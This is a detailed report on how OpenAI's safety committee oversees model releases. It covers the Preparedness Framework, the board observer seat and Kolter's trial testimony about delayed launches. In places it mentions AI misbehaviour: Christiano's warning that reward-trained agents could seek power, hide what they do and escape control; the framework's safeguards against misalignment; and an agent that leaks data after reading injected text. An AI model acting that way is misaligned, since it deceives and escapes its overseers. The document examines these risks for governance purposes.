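A model usually reaches the committee late in the release process. OpenAI's staff test it, a group of senior employees advises on its risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs, sets this order. The committee can review the decision, but the framework does not require a launch to wait for that review.

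OpenAI dated this version April 15, 2025, six months before the recapitalization. It was therefore written for a single OpenAI with a single board, and its wording on who can stop a release differs from the California memorandum's.

### Tests and danger levels

The framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). OpenAI chose them because they could lead to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms through its other safety work. The committee would therefore have to learn about a case like the earlier chatbot in some other way.

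The process applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also applies to agents that go well beyond existing capabilities, even if only OpenAI's staff use them, and to big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. OpenAI did not say how this list relates to the "major model releases" it promised in 2024 to brief the committee on, so the two may not match.

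OpenAI first runs automated tests on each covered model. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a dangerous level. Testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. If the automated tests leave doubt, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", which might include laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

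The two danger levels are High, for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical, for models that create an unprecedented kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI had not worked out the safeguards for Critical models when it wrote the framework, so it committed to halt further development of any such model until it had.

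### The Safety Advisory Group

Staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs a deep dive. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The group bases its rating on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were, and not on test scores alone.

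The group also receives a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the measures against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group may also take competitors into account. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI can lower its own, provided it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. The committee could still insist on the original safeguards, because paragraph 11 of the California memorandum lets it require more than OpenAI's rules require.

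The Safety Advisory Group has little independence from management. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without it, since OpenAI specified that the group cannot "filibuster". But OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. If an executive overruled the group, the committee could ask to see that record.

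The steps after testing depend on the people who run the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### Who decides, and who can reverse the decision

The framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as the chief executive or a person he designates. Leadership has the last word on whether to deploy a model and on whether the risks that remain after safeguards are acceptable. Altman left the committee in September 2024, but he makes the decisions it reviews unless he delegates the job.

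The framework lets the committee see how the process works, review leadership's decisions and demand reports or other information when the board's oversight calls for it. OpenAI gave the full board the power to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action".

Read alone, the framework implies that a worried committee must persuade the full board, including Altman, but under the California memorandum the committee itself can require mitigations and halt releases. Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for leaving the framework inconsistent with the agreements. The memorandum should prevail if the two conflict, because OpenAI can rewrite its own policy but cannot end the agreement without California's consent.

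The board's power is broader than the committee's in one respect, because "reverse a decision" could also mean releasing a model that management had held back. Paragraph 11 only lets the committee be stricter.

The framework also does not mention OpenAI's 2024 promise that the committee would approve its launch criteria. Under the April 2025 version, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership makes the final decision. The committee may have approved this version privately, but the procedure does not require its approval.

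### Why a late "no" costs more

The committee can step in at briefings, by requesting data, and at the "final review" Kolter mentioned in his testimony. The final review does not appear in the framework, so it must come from the committee's own practice or from documents OpenAI has not published.

By the final review, staff have tested the model and built its safeguards, and management probably wants to launch it. To say no, the committee's part-time members have to disagree with people who know the model better and rely on evidence those people prepared. The framework sets no minimum time between management's decision and the launch, so the committee may have to object quickly.

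Suppose the committee thinks that a test of a model's hacking ability was too easy. If it objects during testing, staff can run a harder test alongside the others and may lose no time. If it objects at the final review, OpenAI has to hold back a finished model while staff design and run the new test and interpret the results. By then, customers may be waiting and competitors may be about to launch. Under the mission-only rule, members are supposed to ignore the lost revenue, but they would still know that they were causing the delay.

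This makes requesting data an attractive way to object. The launch may be delayed while staff find the answer, without the committee having to conclude that the model is dangerous or that management was wrong. But members need to know what to ask for, which is hard if they learn of a model's problems only from management's briefing.

There are good reasons to review models late, though. Safeguards are hard to judge before staff have built them, and a half-trained model may behave differently from the final one. A committee that had helped design the tests might also find it harder to criticize them. It would probably be best for the committee to agree on the tests and launch criteria early and then check the results at the end, which is broadly in line with the 2024 promise.

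If the committee sees outside evaluators' findings before a launch, it will not have to rely only on what OpenAI's own staff report. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They are to get "deep access" to internal models and systems, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

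### Which version is in force?

The April 2025 version of the framework appears to still be in force. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fit the systems OpenAI was building. The company dated most of the framework to December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traced the decision to that breach and to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) could not rule out a Critical rating for that model.

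The rewrite was already late by OpenAI's own standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical and had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. In September, after OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, Not For Private Gain found that the text had not changed since April 2025.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework that autumn. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The posts dated October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include an updated Model Spec, its guide to how models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. In November, Business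 Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* described automated tests and expert assessments like those in the 2025 version.

OpenAI's practice has changed more than the document has. Constantin reported that by August the company required new monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which uses roughly 20 percent more computing. In November OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment and from there to release.

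Those reviews could bring the committee in earlier, before OpenAI's staff start using a model for practical work. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, and it did not commit to consulting the committee at any particular stage. The clearest change for the committee is that OpenAI now describes it as part of the Foundation's board.

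### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI launched the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, claimed that the launch broke California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which allows penalties for developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. Not For Private Gain mentioned such claims when it questioned OpenAI's compliance with the Preparedness Framework, but did not say whether they were true.

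Whether OpenAI followed the framework depends partly on what a High cybersecurity rating requires. The framework calls for security controls and for protection against misuse before external release. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also calls for protection against misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions of its own accord. Read alone, that requirement covers any High cyber model that OpenAI's staff use widely.

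OpenAI's strongest defense is in the same row of the table. The risks column says a model could get around OpenAI's technical controls only "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. If the safeguard is meant for that risk, a model without such autonomy might not need it.

Another part of the framework weakens this defense. There, OpenAI listed a misalignment safeguards report as the response whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, whether or not the model has long-range autonomy. The column is headed "Potential response", which gives OpenAI some discretion, but the stricter reading is more natural.

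Under paragraph 11, the committee could have required protection against misalignment whether or not the framework did, so it would not have needed to settle that question. GPT-5.3-Codex may or may not have been one of the two unnamed models in Kolter's testimony.

System cards for future launches are unlikely to show what part the committee played in the decision. For a major deployment, the framework commits OpenAI to publish the scope of its tests, the results, its reasons for deploying and, if the model is rated High, the safeguards. OpenAI made no commitment to publish what the committee asked for or concluded. Outsiders can therefore examine a model's rating, but they have to rely on OpenAI or a witness to learn what the committee did.

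### The framework that carries legal penalties

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI designated it as its official framework under SB 53, so the company can be penalized for breaking it. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

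| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Published | April 2025 (current version) | May 2026 |
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Risks | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
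| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered if they substantially advance capabilities | Covered in some cases |
| Highest danger level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No automatic halt to development |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will use them if it thinks a model warrants it and they are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| The committee | Can review decisions and require information | Receives material updates to the framework |

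Not For Private Gain called the newer framework a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. That criticism is fair on outside testing and on the halt on Critical models, although OpenAI's commitment to outside testing was already conditional in 2025. But the newer framework covers much smaller disasters. It also includes harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

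The newer document names the committee once, in a provision that OpenAI will present the committee with material updates to the framework "for oversight". The provision does not require the committee to approve those updates, and it does not cover model releases. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary, receives the same updates and oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

For more detail on release decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that lets the chief executive decide and the committee review. A lawyer would probably have only a weak argument that this reference makes the committee's review part of the framework that California enforces, because OpenAI presented the appendix as "additional detail" and it does not require a review before each launch. If OpenAI released a model without consulting the committee, California would have a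 better case under the October 2025 memorandum than under SB 53.

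## What does the observer seat on the company board permit?

The observer seat lets Kolter, the committee's chair, attend meetings of the company's board without a vote. At those meetings he can hear about launch plans, budgets and security problems before a model reaches the committee's final review. This gives him a source of information besides management's account of the model, which the committee relies on. The seat does not let him stop a release. The committee holds that power, so he would have to persuade its other members to use it.

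### Paragraph 10

Under paragraph 10 of the agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of the company. The chair has "full observation rights" to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. The company must also give the chair everything its board regularly receives, plus anything else it gives the board on AI safety and security.

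These terms apply to whoever chairs the committee. The memorandum names Kolter only as the chair at the time of the recapitalization, and the Foundation's board could replace him. Of the committee's other members, only Christiano could take over without giving up a directorship. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman would first have to resign from the company's board.

Kolter's right to attend committee meetings may be as useful as his right to attend full board meetings. Paragraph 16 requires the company to have three board committees, covering audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance, and he may attend all three. Only independent directors may sit on them, which excludes Altman because he is an employee. At the pay committee, for example, Kolter could learn whether executives' bonuses depend on launching models by a certain date.

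The company did not sign the memorandum, so Kolter's rights against the company must come from somewhere else, such as its governance guidelines or a contract. If the company denied him access, Bonta's office could accuse the Foundation of breaking its promise, and the Foundation could replace the company's directors. Whether Kolter could enforce his access himself depends on documents that OpenAI has not published.

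### What a board observer is

*The Board Observer*, by Gasaway and Winter, partners at the law firm Skadden, explains that an observer's rights come from a contract with the company. Investors often ask for an observer seat when they want to follow a private company closely but cannot get a directorship. In a January 2024 survey by the National Venture Capital Association, 82 percent of venture capital funds reported using observers. Observers are very rare at public companies, which must publish regular reports.

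Kolter's position differs from both a director's and a typical observer's.

| | Company director | Typical observer | Committee chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes | No | No |
| Information | Almost unrestricted | Whatever the contract grants | The board's regular papers, plus its safety and security papers |
| Confidential legal advice | Shares it with the company | Usually excluded | Not addressed in paragraph 10 |
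| Duty to keep secrets | Part of the duty of loyalty | Only by contract | Not addressed in paragraph 10 |
| Duties of care and loyalty | To the company | None to the company | To the Foundation, as its director |

Board observers' lack of a vote was central to *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2019), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Delaware. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, which controlled a Chinese maker of traditional medicines, had sold shares to the public at $5.50 each without disclosing that the Chinese business had defaulted on a government loan. A bank later auctioned off the business's assets, the share price plummeted, and investors sued.

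The defendants included Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs, non-voting observers chosen by the investment bank that arranged the sale. The investors sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes directors and people "performing similar functions" liable for false statements and omissions in a share offering, even without proof of intent to deceive.

The court ruled for the observers by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Zou and Downs could not vote, that they were aligned with the investment bank rather than the company, and that shareholders could not remove them because their terms ended automatically. The company had warned in its offering document that the two men might "significantly influence" the board's decisions. The majority said that this influence "is not a grant of power at all", and compared them to a respected investment analyst with access to a company's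 managers. The dissenting judge thought the majority had read the word "similar" too narrowly. The trial judge had let the claim proceed, partly because an observer with significant influence might matter more than a director with one vote.

*Obasi* concerns liability under one federal statute, and the court considered only how the offering document described the observers, not what they did in meetings. The case therefore does not settle what Kolter may do in OpenAI's boardroom. Gasaway and Winter report that the federal antitrust agencies have treated observers more like directors, arguing in January 2025 that the ban on sitting on two competitors' boards should cover observers too.

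Still, the ruling helps in judging Kolter's position. Like Zou and Downs, he has no vote on the board, and the company's investors cannot remove him. But Zou and Downs were aligned with a bank that had its own interest in the sale, whereas Kolter comes from the Foundation, which has the same mission as the company. He also has a formal power they lacked, because he holds one vote on a committee that can halt a release.

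### When companies exclude observers

Companies most often exclude observers to protect attorney-client privilege, which lets them keep their lawyers' advice out of court. Directors share the privilege with the company but observers do not, so letting an observer hear the advice can destroy the privilege. According to Gasaway and Winter, observer contracts therefore often withhold privileged papers and bar observers from meetings where the board will discuss them. Many also withhold trade secrets, especially if the observer might be working for a competitor.

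Holloway's *Example Observer Agreement* lets a company withhold information or exclude an observer to protect privilege, keep trade secrets or avoid a conflict of interest. *Board Observers*, a guide for companies by the law firm Stradley Ronon, also recommends a right to exclude observers from discussions with lawyers and from matters that may involve a conflict. An exclusion clause would therefore be normal in a contract for Kolter's seat.

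Companies can also limit what directors learn. Delaware courts recognize that a board can form a committee that excludes a particular director, and that the committee can then consult lawyers confidentially. Under the wording of paragraph 10, the board could not exclude Kolter this way because he may attend every committee meeting, which is a broader right than an ordinary director has.

### What the memorandum leaves open

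Paragraph 10 of the memorandum has no exception that would let the company exclude the observer from privileged discussions, and the words "all" and "full" suggest that the parties did not intend one. The company could argue that lawyers would understand "observation rights" to include the usual exceptions. But paragraph 25 excludes understandings outside the memorandum's text, so the Foundation could not easily rely on a private side agreement when answering to California.

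This could matter after a serious incident, such as one of OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's network. The board would probably ask its lawyers whether OpenAI was liable and whether its safeguards had been reasonable. Kolter would have a strong interest in that advice, but his presence could make it easier for a plaintiff to obtain it. The company could ask him to leave while the lawyers spoke and still give him the full incident report, since privilege protects legal advice and not the facts it is based on. The memorandum does not provide for this sensible compromise. It also does not prevent the company from overusing privilege by having a lawyer present whenever the board discusses safety.

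The right to attend a meeting does not necessarily include the right to speak. Observers can usually ask questions and comment, and Gasaway and Winter treat this as observers' main source of influence. Paragraph 10 doesn't mention a right to speak. Taylor chairs the company's board, so in practice he can probably decide how much Kolter says. He would have little reason to silence Kolter, who could raise the same question at the Foundation's board, which Taylor also chairs. But by then the company's directors might already have made their decision.

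An observer has to keep a company's secrets only if a contract requires it. Kolter has probably signed one, because few companies would let someone without a duty of confidentiality read their board papers. All five members of the committee now attend the company's board as directors or observers, so he should be able to discuss with them what he hears there. It is less clear whether he could take a concern to Bonta's office without the company's permission. If the contract is strict, his promise to the company could conflict with his duty to the Foundation and the public it serves.

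Paragraph 10 entitles Kolter to the information that the company's board receives. If management doesn't tell the board about a failed test, the observer seat gives him no right to learn of it. But the Delaware Department of Justice's press release summarizing the parallel Delaware terms refers to information shared with the company's "directors" rather than its "Board". That could cover information that reaches directors informally, such as a safety warning that Altman gave Taylor by phone. Read literally, it could even cover every safety report that staff send to Altman, who is a director as well as chief executive. OpenAI would probably reject such a broad reading, and a press release is weak evidence for it.

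A smaller gap affects papers that the board receives only once. Kolter gets the board's regular papers whatever their subject, but additional papers only if they relate to safety and security. The company might treat a one-time proposal to move computing power from testing to a new product as a budget matter and not send it to him. He would still hear about it if the board discussed it at a meeting, but the directors could instead approve it by written consent, without a meeting, as OpenAI's board did with the committee's authorities in 2024.

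The committee can fill some of these gaps by requiring reports from management. The observer seat can help it decide what to ask for. For example, if someone mentions a launch date in a budget discussion, the committee could request test results early.

### Would a vote be better?

If Kolter were a director of the company, he would owe it legal duties and would have to weigh stockholders' financial interests in decisions the mission-only rule doesn't cover. A director who had voted to spend heavily on a model's launch might also hesitate to halt it. As an observer, Kolter can judge a release without having approved the business plan behind it.

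The company's investors also have less power over him, since they can vote out a company director but not the committee's chair. As an observer, he owes the company no duties, so investors would have difficulty suing him for neglecting their interests. But according to Gasaway and Winter, observers can be sued for misusing confidential information, and they don't automatically get the deference and legal protection that directors receive.

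As an observer, Kolter has no vote on the decisions that determine how safely OpenAI works from day to day. The Third Circuit listed a board's main functions as choosing senior officers, controlling their pay, delegating authority to them, setting high-level policy, deciding on financing and overseeing the whole enterprise. At OpenAI, these decisions affect how much computing power the safety teams get and how tight the launch schedule is, and they determine whether Altman stays as chief executive. Kolter can watch the directors make these decisions and may be able to argue with them, but they don't have to take his advice.

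Kolter's lack of a vote on the company board may matter less than it seems. He would be one of ten directors, and one vote rarely decides anything unless the others are divided. He also has a vote on the Foundation's board, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so he has an indirect say in who supervises Altman.

Suppose the company's board approves a plan to launch a model in March and cuts testing from eight weeks to three. Kolter hears the discussion and objects, but the plan goes ahead. He can do nothing more as an observer, but as chair he can ask the committee to require more testing and hold the model back until the testing is done. He would need a majority of the committee, and three of its members sit on the board that approved the plan.

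A non-voting observer seat is reasonable for a chair whose main job is to judge whether models are safe. A vote on the company's board would help him more with problems that build up slowly, such as small yearly cuts to the safety team's funding. In that case, there might be no single release dangerous enough for the committee to stop, and the right to approve safety practices would help only if it covered budgets.

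### Paul Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, giving the committee a second AI safety researcher alongside Kolter. While working at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

His observer rights may be narrower than Kolter's. Paragraph 10 grants rights only to the chair. The Foundation's announcement mentions the company's board but not the board's committees, and doesn't specify which papers he receives. The company could probably restrict his access without breaching paragraph 10.

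Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself there from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This keeps him from evaluating OpenAI for the government while helping to govern it, and from evaluating its competitors' models. The recusal appears to cover only his government work, so he can still review OpenAI's models for the committee. The government loses an experienced evaluator while he holds both positions.

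In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that there was a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but cautioned that these estimates were subjective. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

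He was concerned for two reasons. AI systems might soon do all the work of AI research, which could make them improve very quickly, and he thought this could take from several months to several years. Developers also train agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. If people built superintelligent AI without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and most people could die.

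Christiano had written about the whole industry, but the title of a Business Standard article, Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, made this sound like an attack on OpenAI in particular. He described his decision to join as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He was also encouraged that the committee's other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took the issue seriously.

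The committee's clearest power is over releases, but Christiano is concerned about AI that speeds up AI research, which could become dangerous before any release. He wants developers to slow development when necessary, though the committee's authority over training is uncertain. The observer seat could help him notice a problem earlier, because the company's board is likely to discuss large training runs and plans to automate research. To act on it, he would have to rely on the approval right or on persuasion.

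He also wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his presence in the boardroom gives outsiders little reassurance, because they cannot see what he learns there or how the directors respond to him.

### Does Christiano satisfy paragraph 14?

Paragraph 14 gave the Foundation until October 28, 2026, a year after the recapitalization, to have at least one of its current directors, besides the committee's chair, serve only on its own board. Vélez and Vince could not meet this requirement because the Foundation appointed them in July to both its own board and the company's. Christiano was the only new director who might meet it.

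Christiano's observer seat does not disqualify him. The paragraph treats the chair as someone who serves only on the Foundation's board, even though paragraph 10 makes the chair an observer at the company. He qualifies if "current" means a director at the time of the deadline. If it means someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum, he does not qualify, and one of the seven dual directors of October 2025 had to leave the company's board.

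The stricter reading gives "current" more purpose, because anyone serving on a board is a current director and the word adds almost nothing if it refers to the deadline. OpenAI's own description also supports this reading. In a version of *Our structure* from before Christiano joined, OpenAI used "current" for the directors it had at the recapitalization. It wrote that a second one would "transition" to serving exclusively on the Foundation's board, which a newcomer who had never sat on the company's board could not do.

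The Delaware terms suggest the opposite. In its summary, the Delaware Department of Justice required the Foundation to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. It did not use the word "current", and Kolter and Christiano clearly meet the requirement. Not For Private Gain also focused on the number of such directors in November 2025, when it expected there might be as few as two a year later. If the purpose was to have a second director without ties to the company's board, Christiano serves it better than someone who had just spent a year there.

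But the two readings lead to different boards. The Foundation got its second independent member by adding a person, while the number of dual directors rose from seven to nine. Moving an existing director off the company's board would have lowered that number by one.

None of the dual directors appears to have left the company's board by the deadline, since *OpenAI Report Card* still counted only two Foundation directors who were not on it. OpenAI therefore seems to have met Delaware's requirement as the state summarized it, but California's only on the looser reading. It is not publicly known whether Bonta's office accepted that reading. The office could challenge the appointment in the San Francisco court, but would have to argue that a director who never joined the company's board was a worse choice than one who left it.

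## Has the committee delayed a release?

According to its chair, the committee has delayed releases. Besides the two formal delays, Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee's questions had held up other models. The dates of the committee's actions and the lengths of the delays aren't public.

### The November 2025 interview

Kolter said less six months earlier, when O'Brien (2025) asked him about this for the Associated Press article *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*. The interview took place just after OpenAI made its agreements with the attorneys general. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed authorities the committee already had, which matches the wording of the California memorandum. For example, he said, the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met".

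Kolter used the verb "request", as he later did in court, whereas the memorandum uses "require". The rest of his phrase is more informative because it suggests that the committee names particular safeguards and the model can be released once they are in place. Neither the memorandum nor OpenAI's 2024 announcement specifies who decides when a delay ends.

The chair declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required a mitigation, because its proceedings are confidential. His refusal isn't evidence either way, since he would give the same answer whether or not the committee had intervened.

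Kolter was more open about what the committee covers. He said its work was not only about threats to humanity's existence but about "the entire swath of safety and security issues" in widely used AI. His examples included:

- an agent that reads malicious text on the internet and leaks someone's data;
- the security of model weights;
- models that help people design bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks;
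- the effect of chatbots on people's mental health.

The last example is relevant to the imagined chatbot that was below every risk threshold but harmed its heaviest users. OpenAI doesn't have to accept Kolter's view of what counts as safety and security, but he chairs the committee and already counts mental health as part of its job.

O'Brien also spoke to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI policy nonprofit that has often criticized OpenAI. Calvin thought Kolter was a good choice and said he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He thought the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, or could turn out to be only "words on paper", but there was no public evidence at that point to show which it would be.

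### The testimony

Kolter testified as a defense witness on May 12, 2026, according to *Live updates*, KTVU's log of the trial in Oakland. Musk had claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put profit ahead of safety. Kolter told the jury, "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety." He also testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety.

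Not For Private Gain quoted Kolter's trial testimony that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked for information or more data before its final review "many other times", which "wound up actually causing a delay of the model as well". These remarks are on pages 2169 and 2170 of the trial transcript, in volume 11. Kolter also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

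Journalists in the courtroom also reported that there had been two such requests so far (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, The Verge's live blog of the trial). The blog left out the words "sort of", which may be only a habit of speech but could also mean that the requests were less formal than a vote and a written instruction. If so, the two formal delays may not have been very different from the delays caused by questions.

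OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team and another that worked on readiness for AGI. According to the live blog, Kolter testified that other teams were doing some of that research. The 200 people he mentioned included teams working on guardrails, preparedness, alignment, rules for model behavior and investigations. These people would have to answer the committee's questions, so a request for data could delay a launch while they produced it.

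In court, Kolter disclosed the total number of times the committee had intervened, which he had treated as confidential in November. He was OpenAI's own witness, so the company is unlikely to have objected to his discussing the committee. His answer shows that the committee can publish how often it intervenes without revealing anything about an unreleased product, so it would now be hard to argue that a yearly count has to stay secret.

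### How much the testimony proves

The number is credible. Kolter gave it under oath, Musk's lawyers had a reason to challenge it, and OpenAI should have records that would expose a false answer. Not For Private Gain, which has criticized OpenAI and had little reason to exaggerate the committee's activity, also accepted the figure and called it encouraging that the committee had been able to use its powers.

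Kolter was still testifying for the side that benefited from his answer, and he was describing a committee he runs. Two delays without pushback suggest that the committee is active and that management respects it, which helped OpenAI answer the claim that it put profit first. Details such as what was wrong with the two models might have helped less. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so we can't infer from its verdict whether it believed Kolter.

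He testified that he and his colleagues formally requested delays, but did not say outright that the models were delayed. But he added that the questions had caused a delay "as well", which implies that the formal requests did too. The company therefore probably did as the committee asked.

It is harder to say whether the company would have obeyed an order. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI compliant with paragraph 11 based on Kolter's testimony. That rating is partly justified, because the committee asked for delays and apparently got them. But paragraph 11 promises the authority to *require* mitigations, and a request that management accepts doesn't test that authority. The testimony doesn't describe any disagreement in which the committee insisted and the company gave way.

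The committee may have real power even if it only makes requests. If managers know that it could order a halt, they have good reason to agree when it asks, and it never has to give the order. But the testimony would be the same if the committee had no real power and made modest requests of agreeable managers.

Neither delay is dated, and both may well have happened before the recapitalization, when the nonprofit still managed the business. Kolter had chaired the committee for about 20 months when he testified, and roughly two thirds of that time came before that change. If both delays came then, they would show that the committee had influence inside a single organization, but not that it can hold back a model built by a separate company with its own board and shareholders.

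Kolter's phrase "a delay of models" is also ambiguous. One request could have covered several models, or both requests could have concerned the same one. A formal delay could have lasted two days while staff reran a test, or two months while they built a safeguard. A two-month delay would have cost the company far more and would be much better evidence of the committee's independence.

There are several possible explanations for the lack of pushback:

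- Managers may respect the committee's judgment, or agree with the mission-only rule.
- The delays may have been short, or the models may not have been urgent.
- The committee may have made formal requests only when OpenAI's own safety staff were already worried.
- Managers may have argued their case in earlier briefings, so that nobody was left to object by the time of the formal request.

The second explanation seems the most likely, perhaps combined with the third. OpenAI competes with well-funded companies, so a long delay to an important model would normally cause some argument, even among people who all cared about safety. Complete agreement is more plausible if the delay was short. But this is only an inference, and Kolter may have used "pushback" to mean outright resistance rather than ordinary debate.

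The California attorney general's office could find out more without a lawsuit. The agreements provide for regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, where the office could ask for the date and length of each delay and the reason for it. The public has fewer options. OpenAI has to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the first report to disclose when and how the committee had required mitigations or delayed models. It also asked for specific figures on the funding, staff and access to technology the committee had received.

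### Two formal delays, at least 13 launches

Whether two is a lot depends on how many launches the committee could have delayed. OpenAI promised in 2024 to brief the committee on "major model releases" but didn't define the term. One reasonable rule is to count each launch for which OpenAI published a new system card or model card, excluding updates and addenda to earlier cards. OpenAI probably considers a launch major if it writes a full safety report about it.

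| Period | Launches with their own card | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 16 to December 2024 | o1 (the full version); Sora, a video generator | 2 |
| January to June 2025 | Operator, which uses a web browser; o3-mini; deep research; GPT-4.5; o3 and o4-mini, which shared a card | 5 |
| July to December 2025 | ChatGPT agent; gpt-oss; GPT-5; Sora 2; GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 |
| January and February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 |

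The table lists 13 launches. This is a minimum, because the table stops three months before Kolter testified and leaves out addenda such as those for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1. If each formal delay concerned a different launch in the table, the committee formally delayed 15 percent of them. The share would be lower with a longer list.

Kolter said that questions caused "many" delays, but he did not give a number. If there were only five, and each affected a different launch, the committee would have slowed seven of the 13 launches in total. Delay would then be a normal part of OpenAI's release process, affecting more than half of launches. But some of those delays may have lasted only a few hours.

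The ratio has other weaknesses. If the committee held back a model and OpenAI then abandoned it, the model would never have received a card, so the table would omit the most serious kind of intervention. The committee also may not have reviewed every launch on the list. OpenAI may have briefed it mainly on models that could help with weapons or hacking, and Sora, which makes videos, may not have been among them.

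A strong committee could also have a low ratio, if OpenAI's staff expected it to object and fixed problems before the final review. Or staff may have fixed problems for their own reasons, leaving the committee with little to add. A high ratio might mean that the committee was strict or that management kept presenting models that weren't ready. Those two explanations call for opposite reactions, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

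Outsiders have only one total, which covers 20 months and comes from one witness. If the committee reported each year how many launches it reviewed, how many it delayed and for how long, outsiders could see whether it became stricter as the models became more dangerous.

### Three launches from 2025

OpenAI's handling of three models in 2025 drew public attention over safety. The committee might have been involved with any of them, but none can be matched to the delays Kolter described in his testimony.

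OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. The spokesperson did not mention the committee.

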